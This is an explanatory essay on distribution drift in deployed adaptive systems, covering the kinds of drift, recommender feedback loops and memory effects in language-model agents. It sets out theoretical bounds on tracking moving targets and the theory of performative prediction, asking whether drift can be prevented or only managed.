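# Whether slow distribution drift in deployed adaptive systems can be prevented or only managed

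## What can drift, and what it would mean to prevent or manage it

Distribution drift is a change over time in the statistical pattern of the data that a machine-learning system receives or produces. Engineers train the system on past data and then use it on new cases. If the new cases differ from the past data, a model that was accurate at release can become less accurate even if no one changes it.

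Many deployed systems are also adaptive, meaning their behaviour changes after release. Engineers may retrain them on newer data, or the systems may update from a live data stream or store notes from earlier sessions. Adaptation is the usual remedy for drift and also one of its causes. Whether slow drift can be prevented, or only watched and corrected, therefore depends on which change is meant and what counts as prevention.

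### Inputs, outputs and the relation between them

Let X stand for the inputs a system receives and Y for the correct outputs. For a short-video recommender at the Chinese company Kuaishou, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inherit4Rec*, take X to be features of the user, the video and the context, and Y to be what the user then does, such as clicking or watching. The joint distribution Pₜ(X, Y) gives the probability of each pairing of input and correct output at time t. Drift has occurred between times t and u if Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pᵤ(X, Y), which is the definition that Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) adopt in *Characterizing Concept Drift*. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

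Pₜ(X, Y) = Pₜ(X) · Pₜ(Y | X) = Pₜ(Y) · Pₜ(X | Y)

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, so the system receives a different mix of cases while the right answer to each case stays the same. Label shift is a change in P(Y), how common each output is. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same input now calls for a different output. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses the terms this way. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a widely used review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. The narrow sense is more useful for a question about prevention, since only a change in P(Y | X) makes a previously right answer wrong.

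These quantities are linked, so a single event can change several of them. In an example from Webb and colleagues, products a and b each make up half of all output, and a tenth of each is defective. The maker then halves product a's defect rate to 5%. P(X) stays the same, but P(Y | X) changes for product a, which is concept drift. The label frequency also changes, with the overall defect rate falling from 10% to 7.5%, and product a's share of the defective items falls from a half to a third.

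Covariate shift can raise a model's average error even though the right answer for each input stays the same. Models are usually less accurate on the kinds of case that were rare in training, so average error rises if those cases become common. Concept drift can be harder to notice. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a form of it in which the distribution of inputs stays exactly the same. Detecting that form requires fresh labels.

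### Slow, sudden and recurring change

Webb and colleagues describe the tempo of drift using the distance between the distributions at two times. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between its start and its end. Its path length is the sum of all the small movements between them, so it exceeds the magnitude if the distribution wanders or doubles back. Their example of sudden drift is a stock-market crash, which they contrast with a recession, in which prices change slowly over a long period. They call drift gradual if the distance covered in every window of a given length stays below some limit.

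That definition doesn't limit the total drift. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, a limit of 0.01 a month still allows a distance of up to 0.12 after a year and 0.6 after five years, on a scale from 0 to 1. Webb and colleagues suggest refining the existing model after a small abrupt drift and perhaps starting afresh after a large one. Neither suggestion fits slow drift well, because one month's drift seems to justify a refinement at most, while the total over several years may justify a new model.

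The vocabulary for drift is not settled. *CaDrift* (2026) uses "gradual" for a period in which data from an old and a new distribution arrive mixed, and "incremental" for a slight change at every time step, though either can be slow.

Researchers disagree more substantively about recurring change, in which an old distribution comes back. Webb and colleagues treat the seasons as cyclical drift, whereas *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats a predictable cycle as part of the concept and so not as drift. The choice matters in practice because a model that receives the date as an input can learn the cycle, and a relation between X and Y that seemed to change every few months becomes fixed.

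### Three sources

Write fₜ for the system as it stands at time t. Its average error is then

Rₜ(fₜ) = E[ loss(fₜ(X), Y) ], with (X, Y) drawn from Pₜ

The data and the system both have the subscript t because both can change over time. Outside drift is change in the data that would happen without the system; *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the ageing of a population as an example. Self-caused drift is change in the data caused by people or institutions reacting to the system's outputs, as when a disease forecast prompts measures that slow the disease. Researchers call this performativity. System drift is a change in fₜ itself, through updates, memory or a growing context, whether or not the world has changed.

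Outside and self-caused drift can occur together, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put them into one formula. If a company deploys a model with parameters θ at time t, the data that follow have the distribution

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Qₜ

where D(θ) is the population's reaction to the model, Qₜ is the part of the data that the model does not affect, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of that outside part. With αₜ at zero, the company might hope to reach a stable point: a model that is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. Once Qₜ moves, Lee and Zrnic argue, convergence to a fixed model can no longer be the goal, because the stable point may move as well.

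### A video recommender

All three sources act on a video recommender at once. Its audience, for example, is getting older. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, reports that YouTube's weekly reach among people aged 75 and over rose from 28% in 2022 to 33% in 2025, while viewing among 16- to 24-year-olds fell for a second year running. Five percentage points in three years is about 0.14 points a month, too little to notice from one month to the next. The type of drift depends partly on whether the recommender has age as an input. If it does, an older audience is a covariate shift. If it doesn't, viewers with the same recorded features begin to make different choices, so the same change appears as concept drift.

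Rankings also change what people watch, which then becomes training data. This loop is strong on Netflix, where recommendations drive about 80% of viewing, according to Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. They report an experiment on 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received each improvement as engineers released it. In the updated group, a standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays, as both moved away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. Both groups experienced the same new releases and outside events, so the difference comes from the updates. The experiment establishes that the updates changed what people watched, but not whether their tastes changed. Aridor and colleagues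 assume that a recommendation's influence on a viewer stayed the same over the 60 days.

The updates in that experiment were design changes, such as new model architectures and different weights on plays and ratings. Routine updates are smaller and far more frequent. Zhang and colleagues describe how each update at Kuaishou uses the last checkpoint (the model's parameters and training state) and a new batch of user interactions to produce the next checkpoint. A mistake that enters with one batch can therefore pass into later versions. Nightly updates are now relatively slow. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a model that trains continuously on clicks, watch time and conversions such as purchases. It is part of Kuaishou's advertising system, which serves over 400 million users. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) sets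 out a schedule of small local updates within the hour, an hourly synchronisation of all parameters to keep local drift from accumulating, and full retraining after days or weeks if the model needs a fundamental change.

### What "prevent" can mean

In the plainest sense, preventing drift means that the change does not happen. A company can keep its ranker from changing by stopping the updates, but it cannot control the age of its viewers. It could end self-caused drift only by making recommendations that influence nobody, which would defeat their purpose.

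In a weaker sense, prevention means keeping the error Rₜ from rising even though the distribution changes. For example, an audience can age without raising the error if the model takes age into account and was already accurate for older viewers. Concept drift is harder to prevent in this sense because the right answer for the same input changes, and a fixed function cannot give both the old answer and the new one.

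Another possible goal is a permanent bound, under which drift continues but some measure of the damage never exceeds a limit the operator sets in advance. For a learner that follows a moving target, the obvious measure is tracking error, the error that remains because the target keeps moving. Guaranteeing such a bound requires an assumption about how fast the world will change, and usually a continuing supply of information from outside the system. Keeping each step small is not enough, because small steps add up. A bound that holds only while people keep supplying fresh labels is close to what most engineers would call management.

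### What freezing a model leaves in motion

Freezing the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is the most direct attempt at prevention in the plain sense. It replaces fₜ with f₀ and ends system drift in the weights. The error becomes Rₜ(f₀), which still depends on t and is fully exposed to outside drift. In Lee and Zrnic's formula, fixing θ also fixes the reaction D(θ) but does not remove it, because viewers still respond to the frozen ranker. Lee and Zrnic also cite models in which earlier deployments influence present data. In those models, the data could keep changing for some time after a freeze.

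A language model's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen, because its output also depends on its context, the text it receives. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far and anything a memory store has added. *Memento-Skills* (2026) observes that if the weights cannot change, all adaptation has to come through this text.

The effect can be large and welcome. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that makes memory software for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), ran two language models through 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each. Without memory, success rates stayed flat across the four trials. When Claude Sonnet 5 stored a lesson after each task and received the verified solution after each failure, it succeeded in 39.7% of trials, compared with 24.8% without memory.

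Memory can also make a frozen model perform worse. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems on artificial histories of 50 sessions. With gpt-6-luna as the model, a memory that kept summarising its own history had lost 56% of the test facts by the last session. A simpler store that kept every passage lost none of them, but accuracy on those facts still fell by 37 percentage points between session 8 and session 50 because similar entries crowded out the right one.

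A long conversation may be enough to cause drift, even without memory software. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after an activity. GPT-5's stated positions on moral and safety questions shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model, a setting meant to put pressure on its answers. After GPT-5 did its own web research, with no one trying to persuade it, its answers to a set of political questions shifted in only 1.7% of cases. The size of the effect evidently depends a great deal on what fills the context (and on the model), so the larger figure is a poor guide to everyday use. Still, calling a language-model system "frozen" means little without specifying whether its instructions and memory are also fixed.

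### The parts of management

Managing drift means accepting that change will happen and handling it through five tasks: monitoring, deciding, updating, resetting and retiring. Monitoring needs a fixed reference, such as a test set or an earlier version of the system that nobody alters. Netflix, for example, periodically keeps a small fraction of its members on an old recommender, which preserves such a reference.

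Deciding how to respond to drift means judging whether a difference is real, whether it does harm and which source produced it. The remedy depends on the source, such as newer data for an ageing audience or a return to the previous version after a faulty update. Updating usually means retraining, which can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities. To limit this, engineers often mix old examples into the new training data, a practice called replay.

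A reset restores an earlier version or clears a memory. It can undo only system drift, so a restored ranker serves this year's viewers with last year's weights. It may not fully undo system drift either if it misses part of the system's state. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 in which researchers edited an agent's description of itself and then reversed the edit. The agent's answers remained almost as far from the originals as before the reversal. Memories from the edited period may have carried the change forward, or this model may be sensitive to any disturbance of its context. Which explanation is correct remains in dispute.

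Retiring a system is the last resort, for when no update or reset brings the error down to a level its operator can accept.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Only a theorem can support a claim about all future times, and only when its assumptions hold. Lee and Zrnic prove that the accumulated excess error of repeated retraining stays within a limit set by how far the stable point travels. Their proof assumes, among other things, a strongly convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a single bowl) and a population that reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. Deep neural networks do not in general satisfy the first condition, so for a commercial recommender the result is more useful as a guide to which quantities matter than as a guarantee.

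Benchmarks test for drift using historical data. Holzinger and Colletti use, among other data, 37,921 portraits of American high-school students taken between 1905 and 2013. They train a model on everything up to a given period and test it on each period separately, including the later ones. This test is repeatable and measures how much worse a model performs over time if it is left unchanged. But the classifier's outputs cannot affect photographs that have already been taken, so the test cannot measure drift that a system causes itself. Future drift may also be faster or slower than past drift.

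Experiments isolate causes, but they are usually short. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintains an agent's memory, then compared the outcome with a paired run that kept the original model. They used artificial histories because these failures are hard to separate in the logs of working systems. Fifty sessions, or 60 days at Netflix, is a short time to look for slow change.

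Field records cover real use over longer periods than most experiments can, but they have no control group. Ofcom's figures span three years of actual viewing, but they can't be used to determine how much of the rise among viewers over 75 came from YouTube's recommendations and how much would have happened anyway.

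## What theory says about following a moving target

An engineer who retrains a model on drifting data must decide how far back the training data should go. Including older data gives the model more examples, but those examples are more out of date. Learning theorists have studied this tradeoff since the early 1990s and have shown how small a tracking error any method can guarantee. Most of this theory assumes that the data do not react to the model, so it covers drift with outside causes but not drift caused by the model itself, which has a separate theory.

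### The best window

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the trade-off for a classifier with two possible outputs. One labelled example arrives at each step, and the engineer trains on the latest r of them. The excess error is the amount by which the classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best classifier of the same type. Up to constant factors, it is at most

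√(d/r) + rD

The first term is the statistical error from having only r examples. The complexity d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of classifier can label in every possible way (three, for straight lines in a plane). The second term is the drift error. D is the most that any candidate classifier's error rate can change in one step, so over r steps that error rate can change by at most rD.

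A longer window lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best window and the error that goes with it:

r = (d / 4D²)^(1/3), error ≈ 1.9 · (dD)^(1/3)

Suppose d is 10, D is one in a million and the constant factors are all 1. The best window is then about 13,600 examples, with a statistical error of 2.7% and a drift error of 1.4%, for a total of 4.1%. Using a window half or twice that length adds little error, giving totals of 4.5% and 4.6% respectively. If D falls by a factor of eight, the best window becomes four times as long, but the total error only halves.

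Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, points out that when the distribution is fixed, every additional example is useful and the expected error goes to zero as examples accumulate. Under drift, examples beyond a certain age do more harm than good.

Many systems reduce the weight of old examples gradually instead of dropping them at a cutoff. Brock and Nagler (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* that the same trade-off applies, with the effective sample size in place of r. If the weights add up to one, the effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. For example, if each example has 1% less weight than the next newer one, even a very long history counts for only about 199 equally weighted examples.

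### How label noise changes the exponent

The exponent of 1/3 applies when the labels can be noisy in any way. Without noise, some function of the model's type gives every correct label, though that function may change over time. The statistical error then falls roughly as d/r, much faster than √(d/r). Balancing d/r against rD gives a best window of √(d/D) and an error of 2√(dD). With the same d and D as before, the window shrinks to about 3,200 examples and the error to 0.6%.

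Helmbold and Long came within a logarithmic factor of this rate, and Long removed the factor, according to *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015). Helmbold and Long also proved that no method can do better than order √(dD) for some types of classifiers, including linear ones.

Real labels usually lie between these extremes. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers labels whose probability of being wrong varies between inputs but stays below some limit under one half. If that limit is well below one half, the best possible excess error is again of order √(dD), apart from logarithmic factors, but the method that achieves it can take exponential time. For linear classifiers whose two classes have a clear gap between them, the paper gives a fast algorithm whose error scales with D^(1/3). It also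 gives evidence that no fast algorithm can improve on that exponent, though this evidence depends on an unproved conjecture about which problems are computationally hard. If the conjecture is right, a practical learner faces the worse exponent even when its data contain enough information for the better one.

### Why no method escapes the floor

Mazzetto and Upfal prove a matching lower bound for any limit Δᵣ on how far the last r distributions may differ from today's. For every learning method, some sequence of distributions within that limit leaves, with probability at least 1/8, an excess error of at least a constant times the smallest value of √(d/r) + Δᵣ over r. They assume that this smallest value is below 1/3. If the limit is D per step, the smallest value is of order (dD)^(1/3), which Barve and Long had already shown in 1996 to be the best possible rate.

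The proof constructs a case in which only recent labels are informative. There are d equally common inputs, which the model can label in every possible combination. Labels from more than r steps ago are fair coin flips, so they carry no information. Within the last r steps, each input has a small bias towards one of its two labels, and the learner has to find out which. This bias grows towards the present, reaching a size proportional to √(d/r).

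Detecting a bias of size b in a coin takes about 1/b² flips. Here that is about r/d flips, and each input appears about r/d times in the window. The construction makes the bias just small enough that these appearances are too few to detect it. For some pattern of biases, any method therefore picks the less likely label for at least 7/16 of the inputs on average, compared with half for guessing. A longer window doesn't help because the older labels are pure noise.

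The theorem shows how the floor scales with d and D, but not how high it is in a particular application. The constant in the proof is about 0.02. In the example with a best total of 4.1%, the proven floor is about 0.09 percentage points, and the true worst case lies between the two. The construction also needs labels that are close to coin flips, so a limit on label noise permits a lower floor.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

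Earlier methods required D in advance, but engineers rarely know it and often can't estimate it from one example per step. Mazzetto and Upfal's method does not require D. It starts with a window containing only the latest example. At each stage, it compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r and finds the candidate classifier whose error rate differs most between them. If the difference is small enough to be sampling noise, the method doubles the window. If it is larger, the data must have drifted within the last 2r steps, and the method stops at r.

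The stopping rule works because a small difference between the shorter and longer windows means that the longer one's error bound is no worse, while a large difference means that any longer window could contain substantial drift error. The final error is within a constant factor of the error bound for the best window, apart from a very slowly growing term.

The method requires the complexity d as an input, and for many kinds of model, comparing windows is computationally hard. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation with wavelets, which separate a sequence into changes on different time scales. This approach takes one training run, whereas the number of runs in the doubling method grows with the logarithm of the sample size. Mazzetto removes the need to know the complexity in advance for one problem, estimating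 how often each item in a changing list occurs. If the list is an online retailer's catalogue and most purchases involve a few products, Mazzetto's method detects this from the data and can use fewer examples.

### Updating after every example

Many adaptive systems adjust their parameters a little after each example or batch instead of retraining on a window. They usually do this by stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on the newest data. Like the length of a window, the step size determines how much older data influences the parameters, with smaller steps averaging over a longer past.

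Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the expected squared distance between the current parameters and the best ones. Once the effect of the starting point has died away, the bound, up to a constant factor, is

h·s²/m + (D/(m·h))²

Here h is the step size, s measures the noise in each update, and m is the curvature of the loss, or how steeply the error rises away from its minimum. D now means the distance the best parameters move per step. The first term is error from noise, which grows with h, and the second is error from lag, which shrinks as h grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best step size, h = (2D²/(m·s²))^(1/3), provided this is small enough for stable training.

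The table shows the bound for m = s = 1.

| Drift per step, D | Step size, h | Noise term | Lag term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.058 (best) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.088 |
| 0.01 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.301 |
| 0.00125 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.0005 | 0.058 |
| 0.00125 | 0.015 (best) | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.022 |

When drift is eight times slower, the bound at the best step size falls only fourfold, from 0.088 to 0.022. Because the bound is for a squared distance, the distance itself halves, from about 0.30 to 0.15, as in the window formula. Measured in time, though, the learner is further behind, with the gap growing from about 30 steps' worth of drift to almost 120. If the engineer keeps the old step size, the bound falls by just a third, because nearly all that remains is noise.

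Cutler and colleagues note that both terms are tight for this algorithm, so a better analysis would not remove either. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that carries a fraction β of each update into the next, can make the error larger. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, obtain a bound in which momentum multiplies the noise term by 1/(1 − β), or tenfold at the common setting of 0.9. Momentum also keeps moving the parameters towards where the target used to be. For strong momentum, Sahu and colleagues prove that some lag after each change is unavoidable at any step size. A training method that works well on fixed data can therefore be a poor choice for drifting data.

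Like Lee and Zrnic's proof, both of these analyses assume a strongly convex loss. *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (Srikanth and Aggarwal, 2026) drops that assumption for flow matching, a way of training models that generate images and other data. In its setting, an engineer must deploy each round's model before that round's data arrive. Over T rounds in which the target distribution moves a total distance V, the accumulated excess error is of order T^(1/3)·V^(2/3). If the target moves D per round, the average excess error is of order D^(2/3), the same exponent as for gradient descent. Srikanth and Aggarwal also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. They assume that training finds nearly the best fit to past data, and their theorem excludes some common network designs, but their result suggests that the floor is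 not limited to simple models.

### How far this supports "must be managed"

The lower bounds rule out one form of prevention. If the right answers keep changing unpredictably and labels arrive at a finite rate, no method can guarantee that the excess error goes to zero. A permanent bound on that error remains possible under the conditions given earlier, a limit on the speed of change and a steady supply of fresh labels. A model that nobody updates has no comparable protection, since its excess error can grow by an amount of order D at every step. (Benchmarks on dated data show how quickly real models decay.)

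Past data cannot guarantee that D will stay below its limit, so an operator who relies on the bound still has to check whether the drift has sped up. Brock and Nagler call prediction hopeless without an assumption like this limit, since the next distribution could be unrelated to all earlier ones.

The lower bounds are also worst-case results: at least one sequence of changes is this hard to follow, but others can be easier. In an example from Mazzetto and Upfal, the correct labels in two tiny regions flip back and forth, so the distribution changes by D at every step but is never further than D from today's. A window chosen from D alone guarantees an error of order D^(1/3), or about 1% if D is one in a million. The doubling method can use the whole history, and its error falls towards order D, which is 10,000 times smaller for the same D.

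Collecting more labels lowers the floor, because D is the drift per labelled example and falls if more examples arrive in the same period. If the world drifts by V a month and the operator receives n labels a month, D is V/n and the floor is of order (dV/n)^(1/3). Halving the floor takes eight times as many labels, or four times as many in the noise-free case. The floor can be close to zero for a video recommender that records millions of clicks a day, but not for a diagnostic model whose every label requires a biopsy. The calculation assumes that examples are independent, so a thousand clicks from one viewer help less than a thousand from different viewers.

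Hanneke and colleagues prove that if the total drift grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average drift per step goes to zero, a learner's average rate of mistakes can also go to zero in the noise-free case. They also prove the converse for a simple class of linear classifiers. In that proof, a coin toss at each step decides whether the boundary between the classes rotates by the permitted amount or stays put. No method can predict the toss, so every method makes mistakes at a rate proportional to the drift. Srikanth and Aggarwal reach a similar result for a target that changes only a few times. The accumulated error depends mainly on the number of changes, and its average over a long run goes to zero.

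That argument depends on the coin toss, because predictable change, such as a trend or a repeating cycle, need not put a lower limit on the error. Suppose that the correct threshold for a decision rises by the same amount every month. An average over past months always lags behind it, however many months the average covers. A straight line fitted to the whole history does not lag, and its error shrinks as the history grows.

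*Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a general theory. Its learner takes time as an input and produces a sequence of predictors for future dates. Under certain assumptions about how the data evolve, the learner's error converges to the lowest that any predictor could achieve, whereas standard training without time as an input can fail. The experiments use artificial problems and sequences built from standard image collections, so they show that the method can work but not how often real drift is predictable enough for it. The follow-up, *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025), observes that methods which adapt only after a change often fail to anticipate even simple patterns. Baby and colleagues find in simulations that wavelets suited to smooth trends give lower errors than window methods, though they do not prove a faster rate. All of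 these gains depend on the drift continuing to follow the same pattern.

**Data can change without moving the best model.** For squared error, Brock and Nagler show that the drift term depends only on changes in the average outcome for each input. Pure covariate shift therefore adds no drift error, as when a recommender's audience ages and age is one of its inputs. Old data remain useful if they include enough older viewers and the model is flexible enough to treat age groups differently. Sahu and colleagues similarly note that, for gradient descent, D can be zero even when the loss changes considerably, as long as its minimum stays in the same place.

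All of these bounds compare a model with the best one available at the time, so users can see a decline even when the tracking error is zero. One of the two drift measures that Srikanth and Aggarwal use ignores any change that raises every candidate model's error equally. For example, if a hospital's new scanner produces blurrier images, every diagnostic model may become less accurate. Retraining can keep the hospital's model as good as any other, but patients will still receive more wrong diagnoses than before.

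## What theory says when a system changes its own data

When a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The bank's next training set contains outcomes that its own model helped to cause. The bounds on tracking error do not cover this case.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) founded the mathematical theory of self-caused drift with *Performative Prediction*, which uses this example. They assume that the model alone determines the data, so deploying parameters θ always produces the same distribution D(θ) and there is no outside drift. Retraining is then a loop in which the bank deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits a new model to them and deploys that. Perdomo and colleagues study whether the loop ends at a stable point, where retraining returns the model already in use.

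### When retraining settles

Retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability would have to travel to turn the old distribution into the new one. The smoothness β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the slowest rate at which that slope increases away from the loss's minimum.

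The proof assumes that the last retraining moved the parameters by a distance Δ. The data then move by at most εΔ, which changes the slope of the loss at the current best fit by at most βεΔ. Because the slope increases by at least γ per unit of distance, the new best fit is at most (εβ/γ)Δ away. Each change is therefore at most εβ/γ times the previous one. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds of retraining cut the distance to the stable point about a thousandfold. If it is 0.95, the same reduction can take 135 rounds.

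Perdomo and colleagues also construct cases in which retraining never converges because one of the conditions fails. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, prove that γ/β is the exact threshold for gradient descent too. In their simulations, deploying a new model after every example generally worked better when the population reacted weakly to the model, and collecting many examples between deployments generally worked better when it reacted strongly.

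### A stable model need not be the best one

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by a fifth of a percentage point for each point the forecast goes above that. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the chance of heads is then also 75%. A forecast of 83% is too high, because the chance of heads is then only about 77%, but its average squared error is lower because it makes the coin more predictable.

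*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning from steering. Learning reduces error by fitting the data as they are, and steering reduces it by moving the data to where prediction is easier. Each round of retraining involves only learning. At a stable point the data contain no evidence against the model, which the survey compares to an echo chamber. An engineer can check that a model is stable by retraining it on current data. Checking that it is the best model is harder, because current data do not show how people would react to a model that nobody has deployed.

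The stable model and the best model are close together if the population reacts weakly, since the distance between them is at most proportional to ε/γ. Sometimes they coincide, as in an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues where a forecast of a fast trip attracts drivers, who slow the road.

### Decisions made at a cutoff

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption that a system's influence on its data is weak and smooth "patently false in practice". They cite field examples from medicine, education and online search. One reason the assumption fails is that many decisions switch at a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can have a large effect.

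Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk of an illness is at least 50%. Treatment always works, and untreated patients always fall ill. If the forecast is high, patients are treated and stay healthy, so retraining lowers the forecast to zero. The hospital then stops treating patients, they all fall ill, and retraining raises the forecast to 100%. Perdomo and colleagues give this case in abstract form and show that it has no stable point.

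Even where a stable point exists, finding it can be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that just past the convergence threshold, finding a stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. Any algorithm based on repeated refitting needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

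Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the operator choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a noticeably lower error on the combined data. For a convex loss (one with no false minima), a stable mixture always exists, however people react. The hospital could forecast 50% for a random half of its patients and 49.9% for the rest. Half of all patients would then fall ill, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on the combined records. But the hospital would be withholding an effective treatment from a random half of its patients, so a stable mixture is not necessarily a good policy.

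The number of deployments is another constraint. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) had shown that the models produced by ordinary online learning form a stable mixture, but the number of deployments needed grows as a power of the required accuracy. Farina and Perdomo's method needs roughly d·log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. For a risk score with ten parameters and a permitted error of 0.01, that is about 46, ignoring constants. Farina and Perdomo estimate that a large platform may deploy only a few dozen models a year, so the method suits small models but not neural networks with millions of parameters.

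### Strong feedback and the stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches stronger conclusions by assuming more about how people react. In the main example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality f*, which the model cannot change, and partly on the prediction f, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Average watch time is a·f* + b·f, where a is the strength of the quality signal and b is the strength of the feedback.

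Each retraining minimises the average of (f − Y)² + p·f², where Y is the observed watch time and p is a penalty on large predictions. Setting the derivative to zero gives the next model:

f(t+1) = (a·f* + b·f(t)) / (1 + p)

Every round multiplies the distance from the rule's fixed point by b/(1 + p). Retraining therefore converges to a·f*/(1 + p − b) if b lies between −(1 + p) and 1 + p. Without a penalty, b must be below 1, which is also Perdomo and colleagues' threshold for squared error.

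The table follows two videos with a = 1 and b = 1.5. Their qualities are 1 and 2, but the first model predicts 4 and 1.

| Round | Weaker video, p = 0 | Better video, p = 0 | Weaker video, p = 1 | Better video, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 11.50 | 7.25 | 3.13 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 18.25 | 12.88 | 2.84 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 28.38 | 21.31 | 2.63 | 3.05 |
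| Limit | none | none | 2.00 | 4.00 |

With no penalty, the predictions grow without limit and the weaker video stays ahead permanently. With a penalty of p = 1, each prediction approaches 2f*, and the remaining gap shrinks to 75% of its size each round. The better video moves ahead in round 4.

Retraining has corrected the ranking of the videos but not the predicted watch times. At the limit the model predicts 2f*, but people watch for f* + 1.5 · 2f* = 4f*, twice as long. With p = 2, the model would predict two-thirds of f* at the limit, and people would watch for three times the prediction. The scale of the predictions therefore depends on a penalty that the engineer chose. Hardt calls the convergence "directional, not absolute". Directional convergence is enough for ordering videos, but not for telling patients their risk of a disease.

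If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Hardt proves that this version converges to the right direction for any positive b and almost any starting model. Each round multiplies the error, measured as an angle, by at most b/(a + b). When a click depends 90% on placement and 10% on quality, that factor is 0.9, and a tenfold reduction can take 22 rounds. The proof requires some signal from outside the model, so it does not apply to models trained only on their own generated text.

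An engineer can also measure the feedback from two retrainings. In the table with p = 1, the weaker video's prediction falls by 0.5 and then by 0.375. Multiplying the ratio of these falls, 0.75, by 1 + p gives b = 1.5. The engineer can then calculate a·f* without waiting for convergence, as well as the stable point of the original, unpenalized problem. Here that stable point is −2f*, which ranks all the videos in reverse order and predicts negative watch times, so stability alone is evidently not a good reason to choose a model when feedback is this strong.

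The ranking result requires every video to have the same feedback strength. Suppose a sensational video of quality 1 has b = 1.5, because prominent placement helps it a lot, and a sober one of quality 1.5 has b = 0.5. With p = 1, their predictions converge to 2 and 1, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt gives the formula for this case and notes that the limit need not point in the direction of f*. Real videos surely differ in how much they gain from placement, so the assumption of equal feedback strength is the one that most needs testing.

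Hardt proves that when outside drift changes quality or feedback over time, the influence of the starting point still fades with retraining if the penalty is large enough, but there may be no single stable point. If the drift repeats in a cycle, the predictions settle into a cycle too. If quality rises by the same amount every round, the predictions in the p = 1 example trail their moving limit by four rounds, compared with one round without feedback or a penalty. The measurement from two retrainings also stops working, because each change in the predictions now combines the effects of feedback and outside drift.

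### When retraining settles badly or keeps moving

Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, show that retraining can converge to a model with a much higher error than necessary. In their example, the model affects both the mean and the spread of outcomes. Suppose that publishing a forecast θ leads to outcomes whose mean and standard deviation are both 1 + 0.5θ. Retraining converges to a forecast of 2, which matches the mean outcome, but the standard deviation is also 2, so the mean squared error is 4. A forecast of 0 would have a mean squared error of 2.

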